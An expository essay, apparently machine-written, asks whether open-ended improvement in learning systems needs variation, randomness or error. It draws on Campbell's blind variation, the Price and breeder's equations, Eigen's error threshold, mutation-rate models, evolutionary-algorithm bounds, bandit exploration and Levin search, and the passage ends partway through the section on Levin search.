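# Whether variation and imperfection are necessary for open-ended improvement in learning systems

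## The question and its terms

Bacteria reproduce by copying their DNA and dividing in two. If the copying were perfect, every descendant of a given cell would carry the same DNA. Some descendants would still die and others thrive, through luck or location, but the survivors would pass on the same DNA that the dead had carried. Even after a million generations, the population would be no better suited to its surroundings than at the start, because selection would have no inherited differences to act on.

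Cells sometimes make errors when they copy their DNA, and a cell that inherits a changed stretch may divide slightly faster or slower than its neighbours. Evolution by natural selection requires variation (differences among the candidates, here cells), inheritance (offspring resemble their parent, including in any traits that were new in the parent) and selection (in the broadest sense, any rule that keeps or copies some candidates more than others).

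In the bacterial case, the cells differ, the differences arise by chance, and the chance events are mistakes. Another process might have the differences without the chance or the mistakes. We therefore can't conclude from bacteria alone that any system that keeps improving, whether a species, a scientist or a computer program, must vary and make mistakes. If that general law does hold, it probably limits how predictable a self-improving machine can be.

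### Blind and guided variation

The psychologist Donald Campbell gave the supposed law its best-known form in his 1960 paper "Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes". Campbell applied the phrase only to the growth of knowledge, according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, which extends it to every kind of evolution. He allowed no exceptions within that domain, and *Without Miracles*, a book on selection theory, quotes him calling the process "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". Bickhard and Campbell's *Variations in Variation and Selection* later went further, presenting variation and selection as the form of explanation best suited to any case where one thing fits another.

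Variation is blind if it arises without regard to whether it will help, and guided if its source already has information about what is likely to help. A cook who tastes a bland soup and adds salt, for example, is varying the recipe in a guided way.

Blindness and randomness are different properties, though people often use the words interchangeably. Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist who has defended and revised Campbell's theory, gives the example of radar in his slides *Creativity and Discovery as Blind Variation* (2015). The beam sweeps the sky in a fixed order, so it isn't random, but it is blind because nothing aims it at the aircraft. Variation can also be both random and guided. When a language model (a program trained to continue text) proposes a change to a piece of code, a random draw usually picks the words, but training has already shifted the odds towards changes that tend to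 work.

Much of the dispute over Campbell comes from leaving "blind" undefined, as Simonton (2013) complained half a century later in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*. He makes blindness a matter of degree by describing each idea by the probability that the thinker produces it, how useful it is, and how much the thinker knew about its usefulness beforehand. Someone trying ten keys in a lock with no idea which one fits is fully blind, whether she works from left to right or picks at random. If she half remembers that the right key was brass, she is partly guided.

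Gabora (2013) objects that creative work does not fit Campbell's formula at all. Her example is Picasso's series of sketches for *Guernica*. Each sketch changed the standard by which he judged the next, so the sketches never formed a single generation of rivals from which he could select. This objection seems to apply more to the selection half of the formula than to the variation half. Even selection may be compatible with a shifting standard, since organisms also alter the environment that selects them.

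A simpler objection is that people facing a practical problem rarely try things blindly, because they have expectations about what will work. *The Principle of Blind Variation* grants this and argues that those expectations came from earlier trial and error, whose successes people remembered. It is hard to see what could refute this postulate, because one can always suppose an earlier blind step behind any guided one. *Without Miracles* acknowledges that a selection theory of knowledge can be true merely by definition, but holds that it can also take a form that evidence could contradict. The claim could therefore mean that every improvement needs blind variation at the time it happens, or that blind variation occurred somewhere in the history of whatever guides the improvement. An experiment on a running system can test only the first version.

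### Von Neumann's automaton and Turing's fallible machine

The idea had reached machines before Campbell wrote. Von Neumann, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a talk given in September 1948, asked how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. His answer was a design on paper, for an automaton surrounded by a large supply of loose parts. It has three components:

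- A builds whatever machine a coded instruction describes.
- B copies any instruction, without needing to interpret it.
- C is a controller. It has A build the machine that the instruction describes, has B copy the instruction, inserts the copy into the new machine and then cuts the new machine loose.

If the instruction describes A, B and C themselves, the automaton builds a second automaton of the same design, which contains its own copy of the instruction. The second can build a third.

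The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explain that heredity arises because the automaton uses the instruction in two ways: it translates the instruction into a machine and also copies it unchanged. Suppose the instruction also describes an extra device, F, which the automaton makes in addition to reproducing. An accidental change in that part of the instruction leaves A, B and C intact. The automaton still reproduces, but its offspring make a different device, F′, and so do their offspring. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* von Neumann calls this "the typical non-lethal mutant". Arbitrary changes elsewhere would usually be lethal.

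The design shows that a machine can pass on an accidental change, but not that such changes add up to improvement, since it contains no rule for preferring one mutant to another. The automaton also does not need errors to work. If left undisturbed, it copies itself perfectly forever, like the imaginary bacteria.

Von Neumann suspected that there is a minimum level of complication, below which automata can only make simpler automata and above which they can make equal or better ones. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, suggest that a similar threshold governs language models that modify themselves. They propose that these models need introspection, meaning the capacity to simulate their own operations and pick out what to change. Because the support for this consists of proofs about idealised programs and an analogy to real ones, it is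 only a hypothesis about language models, but it emphasises self-description rather than error.

*Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947* (Turing, 1947) answers an argument from mathematical logic against intelligent machines. For certain logical systems, no machine can sort every provable formula from every unprovable one, so a machine built for the job must sometimes fail to answer. A mathematician, the argument goes, would look for new methods and ought to find an answer eventually. Turing replied that the machine could be allowed to give an occasional wrong answer instead of none, since mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new techniques. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". The mistakes he describes are wrong answers that result from attempting hard questions, and his argument does not claim that they cause the machine to improve.

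Three years later Turing (1950) proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, and he explicitly compared this process to evolution. The structure of the machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped this would be faster than evolution, partly because the experimenter is "not restricted to random mutations" and, after tracing a weakness to its cause, can probably think of a change that would fix it. Turing was describing guided variation ten years before Campbell's paper.

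Yet in the same paper Turing also advises that "It is probably wise to include a random element in a learning machine." He illustrates this with a search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can go up from 51 in order, or pick numbers at random. Random picking needs no record of what one has already tried, and it avoids having to work through a long initial stretch with no solutions. It may try the same number twice, but this matters little if there are many solutions. In this example, however, the orderly search is faster. It reaches the only solution, 81, on its 31st try, while random picking with repeats allowed would take 149 tries on average. Turing's case for randomness rested on his belief that learning, unlike this puzzle, has very many solutions, because many different forms of behaviour would satisfy the teacher. He was giving practical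 advice about a kind of search problem, not claiming that randomness is necessary for learning.

### What "open-ended" means

Bacteria adapting to one new sugar improve but may then stop. The stronger claim concerns systems that keep improving. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives a precise definition of such systems. A system produces a series of artifacts, such as organisms, programs or scientific papers, and an observer watches the series and keeps a statistical model of it. The system is open-ended for that observer if the artifacts are both novel and learnable.

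The observer's loss, ℓ(t, T), measures how badly the model built from the first t artifacts predicts a later artifact, number T. E[ ] denotes the average over any randomness.

- Novel: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Freeze the model at any moment, and something harder to predict always lies further ahead.
- Learnable: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. A longer history makes any given artifact easier to predict.

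Neither white noise nor a repeating pattern is open-ended, because an observer soon has nothing left to learn from either. In an endless run of fair coin tosses, an observer who has learned that the coin is fair has an expected loss of one bit on every later toss, so tosses further ahead are no harder to predict than the next one. The same is true of a repeating pattern such as ABABAB, where an observer who has learned the pattern predicts every later letter with zero loss.

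Novelty alone is not enough for open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues imagine a television that shows noise, and a remote control that keeps switching it to a new, arbitrary kind of noise. Each switch may surprise the viewer, but the old channels carry no information about the next one, so having watched more of them does not help the viewer predict it.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, counts as open-ended for expert players, who can learn from its moves and still lose to later versions. An oracle that already knew perfect play would never find anything novel in such a program. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, kept surprising its observers for about a month of training before novelty began to level off, and Hughes and colleagues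 therefore call it finitely open-ended. Every experiment ends, so measurements can only show open-endedness up to some time horizon. A system fails the learnability condition if there is even one artifact that a longer history doesn't make more predictable. Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version in which such failures only have to be improbable.

Neither condition requires improvement. A system could keep producing novel and learnable things that got steadily worse by any standard its users cared about, so open-ended improvement also requires selecting what survives by some standard of better and worse. The conditions don't explicitly require chance or error either, so the definition leaves open whether a deterministic system, one that gives the same result every time from the same starting point, could qualify.

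### Three claims about variation

The supposed law divides into three claims:

- Claim A: some variation is necessary for open-ended improvement.
- Claim B: the variation must be random, or at least blind.
- Claim C: the variation must come from error, that is, from copies that differ from their originals in ways nobody intended.

C is the most demanding claim. It implies A and more or less implies B, since an unintended slip is hardly aimed at being useful. Neither A nor B implies C. Turing's experimenter, who finds a fault and designs a change to cure it, supplies variation that is neither blind nor mistaken. The radar sweep is blind, but it is neither random nor mistaken. Evidence for A is therefore not evidence for C, although many writers on evolution and creativity treat it as such.

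Even A depends on how "variation" is defined. If successive versions of a single system count as variation, then anything that improves has varied, and A is true by definition. A has content only if variation means differences among candidates that a process can choose between. Under that definition, A could be false for a learner that holds one candidate at a time and calculates its next version directly.

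"Necessary" also differs from "helpful" and "sufficient". A necessary ingredient is one without which improvement stops, whatever else the system has. A helpful ingredient makes improvement faster or carries it further, though other means might do the same. A sufficient ingredient keeps improvement going by itself, and variation is plainly not sufficient, since white noise has plenty of it and does not improve. If removing randomness makes a thousand systems worse, that shows only that randomness helped those systems. A single system that keeps improving without randomness shows that it was not necessary, at least for as long as the experiment ran.

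The answer matters for controllability, which is how far people can predict, limit, correct and stop what a system becomes. People can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a person may be able to stop a machine at any moment without being able to predict what it will do next.

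## What the mathematics of selection proves about variation

Around 1970, George Price found an equation that splits any change in the average value of a trait in a population into the part due to selection and the part due to everything else. We can use it to work out exactly where selection needs variation and where improvement might be possible without it.

### The Price equation

Take a population of parents. For parent number i:

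- zᵢ is its trait, say its height in centimetres.
- wᵢ is its fitness, meaning the number of offspring it leaves.
- Δzᵢ is the average height of its offspring minus its own height.

E( ) denotes an average over all the parents. Write z̄ for their average height and w̄ for their average number of offspring. To get the average height of the next generation, z̄′, add up the heights of all the offspring and divide by how many there are:

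z̄′ = E(w(z + Δz)) / w̄ = E(wz) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

Now subtract z̄ from both sides. The covariance of fitness and height, Cov(w, z), equals E(wz) − w̄z̄. It is positive if taller parents tend to leave more offspring. The change in the average is therefore

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

Cov(w, z) / w̄ is the selection term. E(wΔz) / w̄ is the transmission term, the average difference between offspring and parent, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. "Transmission" is a loose name. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) emphasises that this term includes every cause of change other than selection, even lightning strikes and new sources of food.

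Suppose there are four plants, and each offspring grows exactly as tall as its parent.

| Plant | Height (cm) | Offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 11 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 |

The average height is 10 cm and the average number of offspring is 2. The average product of height and offspring number, E(wz), is (0 + 18 + 22 + 48) / 4 = 22, so the covariance is 22 − (10 × 2) = 2 and the selection term is 2 / 2 = 1 cm. This matches the direct count, in which the offspring's average height is 11 cm.

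If all four plants are 10 cm tall and leave the same numbers of offspring as before, E(wz) is 20, and the covariance and the selection term are both zero. Selection has not changed the average height, even though one plant left no offspring and another left four. This holds for any numbers of offspring. Gardner (2020) points out in *Price's equation made clear* that the covariance always equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fit line relating fitness to the trait. In the table, that is 2.5 × 0.8. If the trait doesn't vary, its variance is zero and so is the covariance.

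So claim A is true of selection, which has no effect without variation. But the transmission term can change the average even when the parents are identical. If every offspring of the four identical plants grows 1 cm taller than its parent, the average rises by 1 cm.

Critics call the Price equation empty. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's remark that you win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to hear exactly that, and that the equation is meant to define selection, not to predict what a population will do. No experiment could therefore contradict it, but nobody can forecast evolution from it alone. It tracks only averages, so, as *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) notes, one can't apply it repeatedly to follow later generations without more information about how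 the trait is distributed.

### Improvement through transmission

Biologists can usually ignore the transmission term. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, explains that DNA copying is faithful and that mutations are random with respect to function, so in most cases their effects on a trait average out to about zero. A steady trend in a genetic trait is therefore good evidence of selection. The transmission term matters more when people learn from each other, because they change what they learn in consistent directions.

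Nettle illustrates this with simulations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, in which each new singer learns from five in the previous generation. In one simulation, learners prefer teachers with simple, predictable songs, and songs become simpler through selection. In another, learners choose teachers at random but forget some of the surprising notes and fill in more obvious ones. Songs become simpler at almost the same pace, though the selection term stays near zero. In a third, learners prefer teachers with complicated songs, but songs still become simpler because forgetting outweighs selection. If songs improve by becoming easier to learn and sing, all three populations improve, but only the first does so by selection.

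Many neural networks learn by gradient descent, a form of guided learning. It calculates how a small change in each of the network's adjustable numbers would affect performance, then shifts them all in the direction that improves performance. If we treat one such network as a population of one, its covariance is zero, so all of its improvement also falls under transmission.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes a step of learning as Δθ = Mf + b + ξ, where θ stands for the learner's adjustable numbers. The force f is the slope of performance, M rescales the step, b covers extras such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is noise that averages zero. When a population evolves, M is the covariance matrix of its traits, so if all the members are identical, M is zero and f has no effect. But a single learner can obtain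 M in other ways. Newton's method, for instance, calculates it from the curvature of the performance function at one point. Frank therefore groups this kind of learning with selection.

The two schemes differ in their bookkeeping, but under either one, a learner that calculates its next step can improve without rival candidates and with ξ equal to zero. This contradicts claim A for a single step of learning, but not yet for learning that continues indefinitely.

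### The breeder's equation and the exhaustion of variation

Real plants are rarely exactly as tall as their parents, partly because height also depends on soil and light. Plant breeders account for this with heritability, h², which in a simple one-parent model is the share of a parent's deviation from the population mean that its offspring inherit. If h² is 0.4, the offspring of a plant 2 cm taller than the mean will, on average, be 0.8 cm taller than the mean.

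The breeder's equation then follows from Price's. Let S, the selection differential, be the selection term, which was 1 cm in the table. Each parent's offspring lose a share 1 − h² of its deviation, so the transmission term is −(1 − h²)S, here −0.6 cm. Adding the two terms gives the response R:

R = h²S = 0.4 × 1 cm = 0.4 cm

If the plants are identical, the selection differential S is 0. If their heights differ only because some grew in better soil, the heritability h² is 0, and the breeder gets no response however strictly she selects. Selection therefore produces a response only when the variation is heritable.

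Without mutation, selection uses up the variation it depends on. *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov, 2017) reviews models of populations that contain several types with fixed fitnesses. In the models without mutation, average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness. Suppose half the population leaves one offspring each and half leaves two. Average fitness is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the average rises to about 1.67 in the next generation, then to 1.8 and 1.89. It approaches 2 but never passes it, because the fitter type takes over and no better type exists to replace it.

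Selection among a fixed set of types can't produce open-ended improvement, because it can only find the best type already present. This is a stronger result than the Price equation gives by itself. Open-ended improvement needs a source of new types, but the mathematics does not require that source to be chance or error.

### How much error a lineage can survive

In nature, new types come largely from copying errors, but there is a limit to how much improvement more errors can bring. The chemist Manfred Eigen showed why in 1971, while studying the origin of life. He modelled a population of molecules as sequences of letters that copy themselves imperfectly.

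Suppose one "master" sequence copies itself σ times as fast as every other sequence. It has L sites, and each site has a probability u of changing in one copying. A copy is perfect only if every site survives unchanged, which has probability (1 − u)ᴸ. Ignore the tiny chance that a mutant changes back into the master. The master then holds its place only if its faster copying makes up for its spoiled copies:

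σ(1 − u)ᴸ > 1

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that −ln(1 − u) is very close to u when u is small, gives

L < ln σ / u

With σ = 10, an error rate of 0.001 allows about 2,300 sites, and a rate of 0.000000001 allows about 2.3 billion. Beyond this limit, which biologists call the error threshold, the master no longer stands out from its mutants, and sequences of every kind become roughly equally common. In an example from Bratus and colleagues, a master with 100 sites and σ = 10 reaches the threshold at an error rate of about 2.3% per site. At that rate only one copy in ten is perfect, which exactly cancels the master's tenfold advantage.

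Copying accuracy affects the permitted length of a sequence more than fitness does. Raising the fitness advantage σ from 10 to 100 only doubles that length, whereas cutting the error rate tenfold multiplies it by ten. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) estimates that molecules copying themselves without proofreading make between one error in 100 sites and one in 1,000, which limits them to roughly 100 to 1,000 sites. Proofreading permits longer sequences but uses energy. It also needs machinery that short sequences have no room to encode, so sequences need error correction before they can grow long enough to encode it. This puzzle is known as Eigen's paradox.

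Bratus and colleagues warn that the formula applies only when one sequence is fitter than all the others and the others are equally fit, and that some other arrangements of fitness have no sharp threshold. The formula sets a maximum error rate but no minimum. A lineage needs accurate copying just to keep a long, useful sequence, so complexity depends on accuracy.

### Whether selection favours mutation

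Organisms carry genes that affect how accurately they copy their other genes, so mutation rates can themselves evolve. To study this, theorists imagine a modifier gene, which changes the mutation rate but has no direct effect on survival or reproduction. It can spread only by ending up in the same organisms as good versions of other genes.

From the 1970s onward, Marcus Feldman, Uri Liberman and others showed in many models that modifier genes that lower the mutation rate spread in a large population that has settled into a balance between selection and mutation in a constant environment. The common types in such a population are already good, so mutation mostly turns their offspring into worse ones, and lineages that mutate less keep more of their good genes. Altenberg (2009), in *An Evolutionary Reduction Principle for Mutation Rates at Multiple Loci*, extends this reduction principle to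 many genes that mutate independently, and finds that the rate at one gene may rise if the rates at others fall enough to compensate. He also calculates that a modifier that abolishes mutation has the largest possible advantage, equal to the fitness of the best type divided by the average fitness. If the average is 5% below the best, such a modifier gains about 5% per generation.

The review *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* concludes that, under these conditions, the only mutation rate that no rival can displace is the lowest possible one, typically zero.

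Evolution would then be removing the source of its own future improvement. This can happen because selection has no foresight, and a population at equilibrium in a constant environment has stopped improving anyway. But the result counts against the idea that organisms make copying errors because errors are good for them. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* summarises one explanation for why real organisms still mutate, the drift-barrier hypothesis. On this view, selection lowers the mutation rate until genetic drift, meaning chance changes in how common genes are, stops it from falling further. Errors would then persist because selection cannot eliminate them.

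When the environment changes, selection can favour a mutation rate above zero. Kimura (1967), in *On the evolutionary adjustment of spontaneous mutation rates*, treated a species' mutation rate as a product of evolution, like any bodily trait, and compared the harm that mutations do with the harm of failing to keep up with new conditions. Egbert Leigh (1970) modelled a modifier gene in an environment that alternates between two states. Ishii, Matsuda and colleagues (1989), in *Evolutionarily Stable Mutation Rate in a Periodically Changing Environment*, later derived a general formula and found that if the modifier is always inherited with the gene under selection, evolution settles on the optimal rate, whether the changes are regular or random. Recombination, which shuffles genes between lineages, can separate a modifier from the useful mutations it produced.

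*Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* gives a rule of thumb for such models. If the environment switches every T generations on average, a lineage with a mutation rate of about 1/T eventually dominates, provided selection is strong and about equally strong in both environments. In a rough calculation, a lineage with mutation rate μ keeps a fraction (1 − μ)ᵀ, or about e^(−μT), of the growth that perfect copying would have given over T generations. When the environment switches, only the lineage's mutants do well, and their share is proportional to μ. The lineage's success is therefore proportional to μe^(−μT), which is greatest at μ = 1/T. If the environment switches every 1,000 generations, that is one mutation per 1,000 copyings of the gene.

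*On the relationship between mutation rates and growth rates* shows that a population in a changing environment grows fastest at some positive mutation rate, but that zero is always a local maximum, so any sufficiently small increase from zero slows growth. This is probably because very rare mutants can't take over before the environment switches back, and until then they only slow the population's growth. A population that starts with a low mutation rate may therefore evolve towards zero even though it would grow faster at a higher rate.

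These models are good evidence that the benefits of blind mutation can outweigh its harms. They are weaker evidence for claim B, because they give the lineage no alternative to blind mutation. A lineage whose members could detect new conditions and switch in response would not have to carry badly adapted mutants through the long periods between changes. The improvement is also not open-ended, because the population only alternates between the same two types.

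### A proof about gene networks

Borriello, Walker and Laubichler (2019) argue in *A unified formal framework for developmental and evolutionary change* that networks of genes can achieve open-ended evolution if they acquire mutated copies of their genes, but not if the copies are exact.

In the model, each gene is either on or off. At every step, a gene adds up the signals from the genes that are on, +1 from those that activate it and −1 from those that inhibit it, and switches on if the total exceeds its threshold. The network eventually settles into a fixed pattern or a repeating cycle. The pattern of a few chosen genes defines the cell type. The worked example has eight genes, three of which define the type. More than 80% of the starting states lead to type 1 (on, off, on), nearly all the rest lead to type 2 (on, on, off), and none lead to type 3 (on, off, off).

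The proof that mutation is sufficient starts by copying any gene repeatedly, altering one of its outgoing links each time, until a copy activates only itself and one target gene. Enough copies of this new gene will outweigh every signal that opposes them. For example, a target with a threshold of 1 and three inhibitors needs five copies. A similar construction forces a target off, so mutation can produce any cell type. In practice, far fewer steps may be enough. In the worked example, two mutated copies lead 88% of starting states to type 2, and one more leads 92% to type 3.

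The argument that mutation is necessary uses the original eight-gene network, with exact copies of genes added. Adding more exact copies of any one gene never makes type 2 more common, and exact copying never produces type 3.

Much of this follows from the definitions. Borriello and colleagues call a network open-ended if it can acquire "any possible phenotype, given a high enough number of mutated gene replicas", so their definition already includes mutation. The impossibility result compares mutation with only one alternative, exact duplication, and relies on one network. A single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that exact duplication can always produce any cell type, but not to show that every process without mutation must fail.

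Another part of the same paper describes such a process. If a signal from outside the cell holds gene 7 on, every starting state leads to type 2. Holding gene 8 on produces a type with all three defining genes on, which the undisturbed network never reaches. No gene mutates in either case, so new cell types can arise without mutation. But the paper treats these changes as development within one organism's lifetime, and they last only as long as the signal does, so they don't amount to open-ended evolution.

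Borriello and colleagues also choose the "mutations" in the worked example by checking every permitted change to every copied gene and picking the one that most promotes the cell type they want. This is guided selection from a complete list, with no randomness or error, so it can't support claim B or C.

The model's own rules provide a better argument for claim A. An exact copy of a gene receives the same signals as the original and has the same threshold, so after one step the two are always on or off together. An eight-gene network can therefore show at most 2⁸ = 256 distinct patterns after that step, however many exact copies it acquires, and with no outside signals it must eventually start repeating them. Only copies that differ from their originals can raise that limit. But a fixed rule, such as redirecting one link in every new copy, would make them differ just as well as a random error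 would.

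## What search theory proves about randomness

Computer scientists can test whether a search must choose its changes at random or only needs to try different ones. They write one search that picks changes at random and another that tries them in a fixed order, then count the tries each needs.

### Setting bits in random and fixed order

Suppose a searcher has a string of n bits (0s and 1s), and the right setting for every bit is 1. The searcher doesn't know this. It can submit any string, but it learns only how many bits are right.

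The simplest evolutionary algorithm keeps one string. On each try it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability c/n, and keeps the copy unless it scores worse. Witt (2011), in *Tight Bounds on the Optimization Time of the (1+1) EA*, proved that this takes on average about

(eᶜ / c) · n · ln n

tries. For n = 100 and c = 1 the formula gives about 1,250, ignoring smaller terms that grow in proportion to n. With c = 2 it gives about 1,700. As c shrinks towards 0 the number grows without limit, and at c = 0 the string never changes, so the algorithm never finishes unless it happens to start with all 1s.

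Correcting the last few bits takes most of the time. When only one bit is wrong, a useful copy must flip that bit and no other, which happens about once in 270 tries. When s bits are wrong, a useful flip is about s times as likely. The total is therefore roughly 270 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) tries, and the sum grows like ln n.

A searcher with no random step can flip the first bit, keep the change if the score rises, undo it if the score falls, and then move on to the next bit. After scoring the starting string, it needs 100 tries, about a twelfth of what the evolutionary algorithm needs. Better tuning would not close the gap, because Witt also proved that c = 1 is the best setting. Apart from smaller terms, no algorithm that varies strings only by flipping each bit independently with a fixed probability can beat the evolutionary algorithm at that setting. Both searchers have to try changes,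 as claim A requires, but the changes don't have to be random.

The orderly searcher does have to remember which bit comes next. Doerr and Lengler (2015), in *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions*, studied searchers that store a single string and learn only whether a new string is better, equal or worse. If a deterministic searcher of this kind rejects a string, it is back where it was, so it proposes the same string forever. If it never rejects anything, it needs on the order of 2ⁿ tries on average. Flipping one randomly chosen bit at a time avoids the loop and takes on the order of n ln n tries.

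A deterministic searcher that can store a second string, however, needs at most n + 1 tries. It keeps two strings that differ at a single position, and that position records where it is in the search. Randomness was only a substitute for a small amount of memory, which is the advantage Turing saw in it for his number puzzle. Bacteria are much like the searcher with one string, since a lineage keeps no record of failed mutations.

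### Where random choice helps

Randomness can protect a searcher from bad luck or a hostile opponent. In the ten-key example, if someone always tries the keys from left to right, an opponent who knows this can put the right key last and make her try all ten. If she tries them in random order, she needs 5.5 tries on average wherever the opponent puts the right key.

But if the keys already hang in random order, going from left to right also takes 5.5 tries on average. This is an instance of Yao's principle, which *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Carola Doerr, 2018) describes as the most powerful tool for proving limits on random search. Using a random method is equivalent to picking a deterministic method at random and following it. Its average time on any given mix of problems is therefore an average of the times of those deterministic methods, and at least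 one of them must do as well as that average. So randomness is never necessary for a known mix of problems, and it can help only if the searcher must also do well on the worst problem in the set.

The argument assumes that searchers can remember everything they have tried, so it doesn't cover the searcher that can remember only one string. It also doesn't show how much randomness helps in the worst case. Carola Doerr notes that random methods provably beat all deterministic ones on some sets of problems and only match them on others, and that nobody has a general account of which sets benefit from randomness.

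Randomness can also help when several bits must change together. Suppose the score rises until 92 of 100 bits are right, then drops sharply and stays low until all 100 are right. A string with 92 correct bits can improve only by flipping its eight wrong bits at once. This happens about once in 25 quadrillion tries at the usual mutation rate of 1/n, where n is the number of bits, and about once in 1.3 trillion at a rate of 8/n.

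Benjamin Doerr, Le and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Genetic Algorithms*, proved that the best rate for a jump of m bits is about m/n, which cuts the expected number of tries from about e · nᵐ to about (e/m)ᵐ · nᵐ. A fixed rate even slightly off this value multiplies the expected number of tries by a factor that grows exponentially with m. Because a searcher rarely knows m in advance, they pick a new rate, α/n, for every copy. In their experiments the probability of each α was proportional to 1/α^1.5, so with n = 100, about 43% of copies get the rate 1/n and about 2% still get 8/n. On jumps of eight bits, this method was at least 2,000 times faster than the usual rate at every string length they tested, from 20 to 150 bits.

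Choosing the rate at random makes up for not knowing m, but a fixed order can do that too. A searcher could flip each bit on its own, then every pair, then every triple and so on. It would reach the right set of eight within about 203 billion tries, which is fewer than even the best random rate needs on average. This problem requires large changes, but they don't have to be random. A hint about which bits belong together would save far more tries than either method.

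### Exploration without randomness

In the problems so far, the same string always gets the same score. If results are uncertain, a learner must also decide how often to retry an option that did badly. The standard model is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine. Suppose option A succeeds 50% of the time and option B 60%, and the learner must choose between them repeatedly without knowing these rates. Each choice of A yields 0.1 fewer successes on average than B, and the sum of these shortfalls is the learner's loss.

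Suppose option A succeeds with probability 0.5 and option B with probability 0.6. A learner tries each once, then always picks the one with the higher success rate so far. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, A succeeds on its first try and B fails. B's observed success rate is then zero, and A's can never fall to zero, so the learner never tries B again. Over T choices, the learner's average loss is therefore at least 0.2 × 0.1 × T = 0.02T, or 20,000 missed successes in a million choices.

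In 1985 Lai and Robbins proved a lower bound on how much exploration a good learner needs. Their bound applies to any learner whose loss grows more slowly than every power of T, whatever the two success rates are. (This excludes a learner that always picks B, which would do terribly if A were better.) In the long run, such a learner must choose the worse option at least about ln T / D times. D measures how much evidence one try of A gives, on average, that its success rate is 0.5 and not 0.6:

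D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

The learner must therefore choose A about 49 ln T times, for a total loss of about 4.9 ln T. Over a million choices, it would choose A about 680 times and lose about 68, though the bound holds exactly only in the limit of large T. Because ln T never stops growing, a learner that does well on every such problem can never entirely stop exploring, although it explores more and more rarely.

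The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, does this without any random step. In the version that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002, the learner tries each option once and then always chooses the one with the highest value of

success rate so far + √(2 ln t / k)

Here t is the total number of choices the learner has made and k is the number of times it has chosen that option. The second term grows slowly while the learner neglects an option and shrinks when the learner tries it. After the unlucky start, UCB returns to B by the seventh choice at the latest, even if A has succeeded every time. Its average loss in this example is at most about 80 ln T, or about 1,100 in a million choices. This bound is well above the Lai–Robbins minimum but grows at the same logarithmic rate, and later refinements of the rule reach the minimum in the long run.

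Bandits therefore support claim A, since the learner has to keep trying an option that looks worse, but a formula can decide when.

Some learners don't need to explore even that much. In *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) consider problems such as a doctor choosing between two treatments whose benefits depend on the patient's traits. Exploring would mean giving some patients the treatment the doctor believes is worse for them, which may be unethical. But suppose that, whatever the doctor currently believes, each treatment looks better for a sufficiently varied group of patients. The doctor can then give every patient the treatment that looks best and still learn about both. Bastani and colleagues prove that, with two options, benefits that depend linearly on the traits and some technical conditions, the loss from always choosing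 this way grows only like ln T, the best possible rate.

If the patients are too alike, the doctor may get stuck on the wrong treatment, just as the first bandit learner did. So Bastani and colleagues also propose a learner that starts without exploring, checks whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should, and begins to explore only if they aren't. They cite a test in which a learner that never explored beat a wide range of exploring ones on more than 400 of 524 datasets.

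This is not a counterexample to claim A, because the doctor still tries both treatments and the variation comes from the patients. The improvement is also not open-ended, since the doctor can do no better than choose the right treatment for each patient. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argue that to keep getting more capable, a learner must also explore by seeking out new tasks, because it eventually learns all it can from a fixed environment. Their argument is not a theorem, and it doesn't require chance. They warn that taking random actions is often an inefficient way to find useful experience. None of these results accounts for fatal or irreversible choices, which make exploration dangerous.

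### Searching every program

A bandit learner chooses from a short list that someone else has drawn up. Open-ended improvement needs an endless supply of new candidates, but even this doesn't require chance, because a computer can list all possible programs in order of length. Leonid Levin described an efficient way to search such a list in 1973. In phase i, the search runs every program of up to i bits, giving a program of l bits 2^(i−l) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. In phase 11, each of these programs gets twice as many steps.

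If no program in the list is the beginning of another, phase i takes at most 2ⁱ steps in total. If a program of l bits solves the problem in t steps, the search gives that program enough time to finish after at most about 4 · 2ˡ · t steps. As problems of the same kind get larger, t grows but 2ˡ stays the same, so the search is as fast as the best program for that kind of problem, apart from a constant factor.

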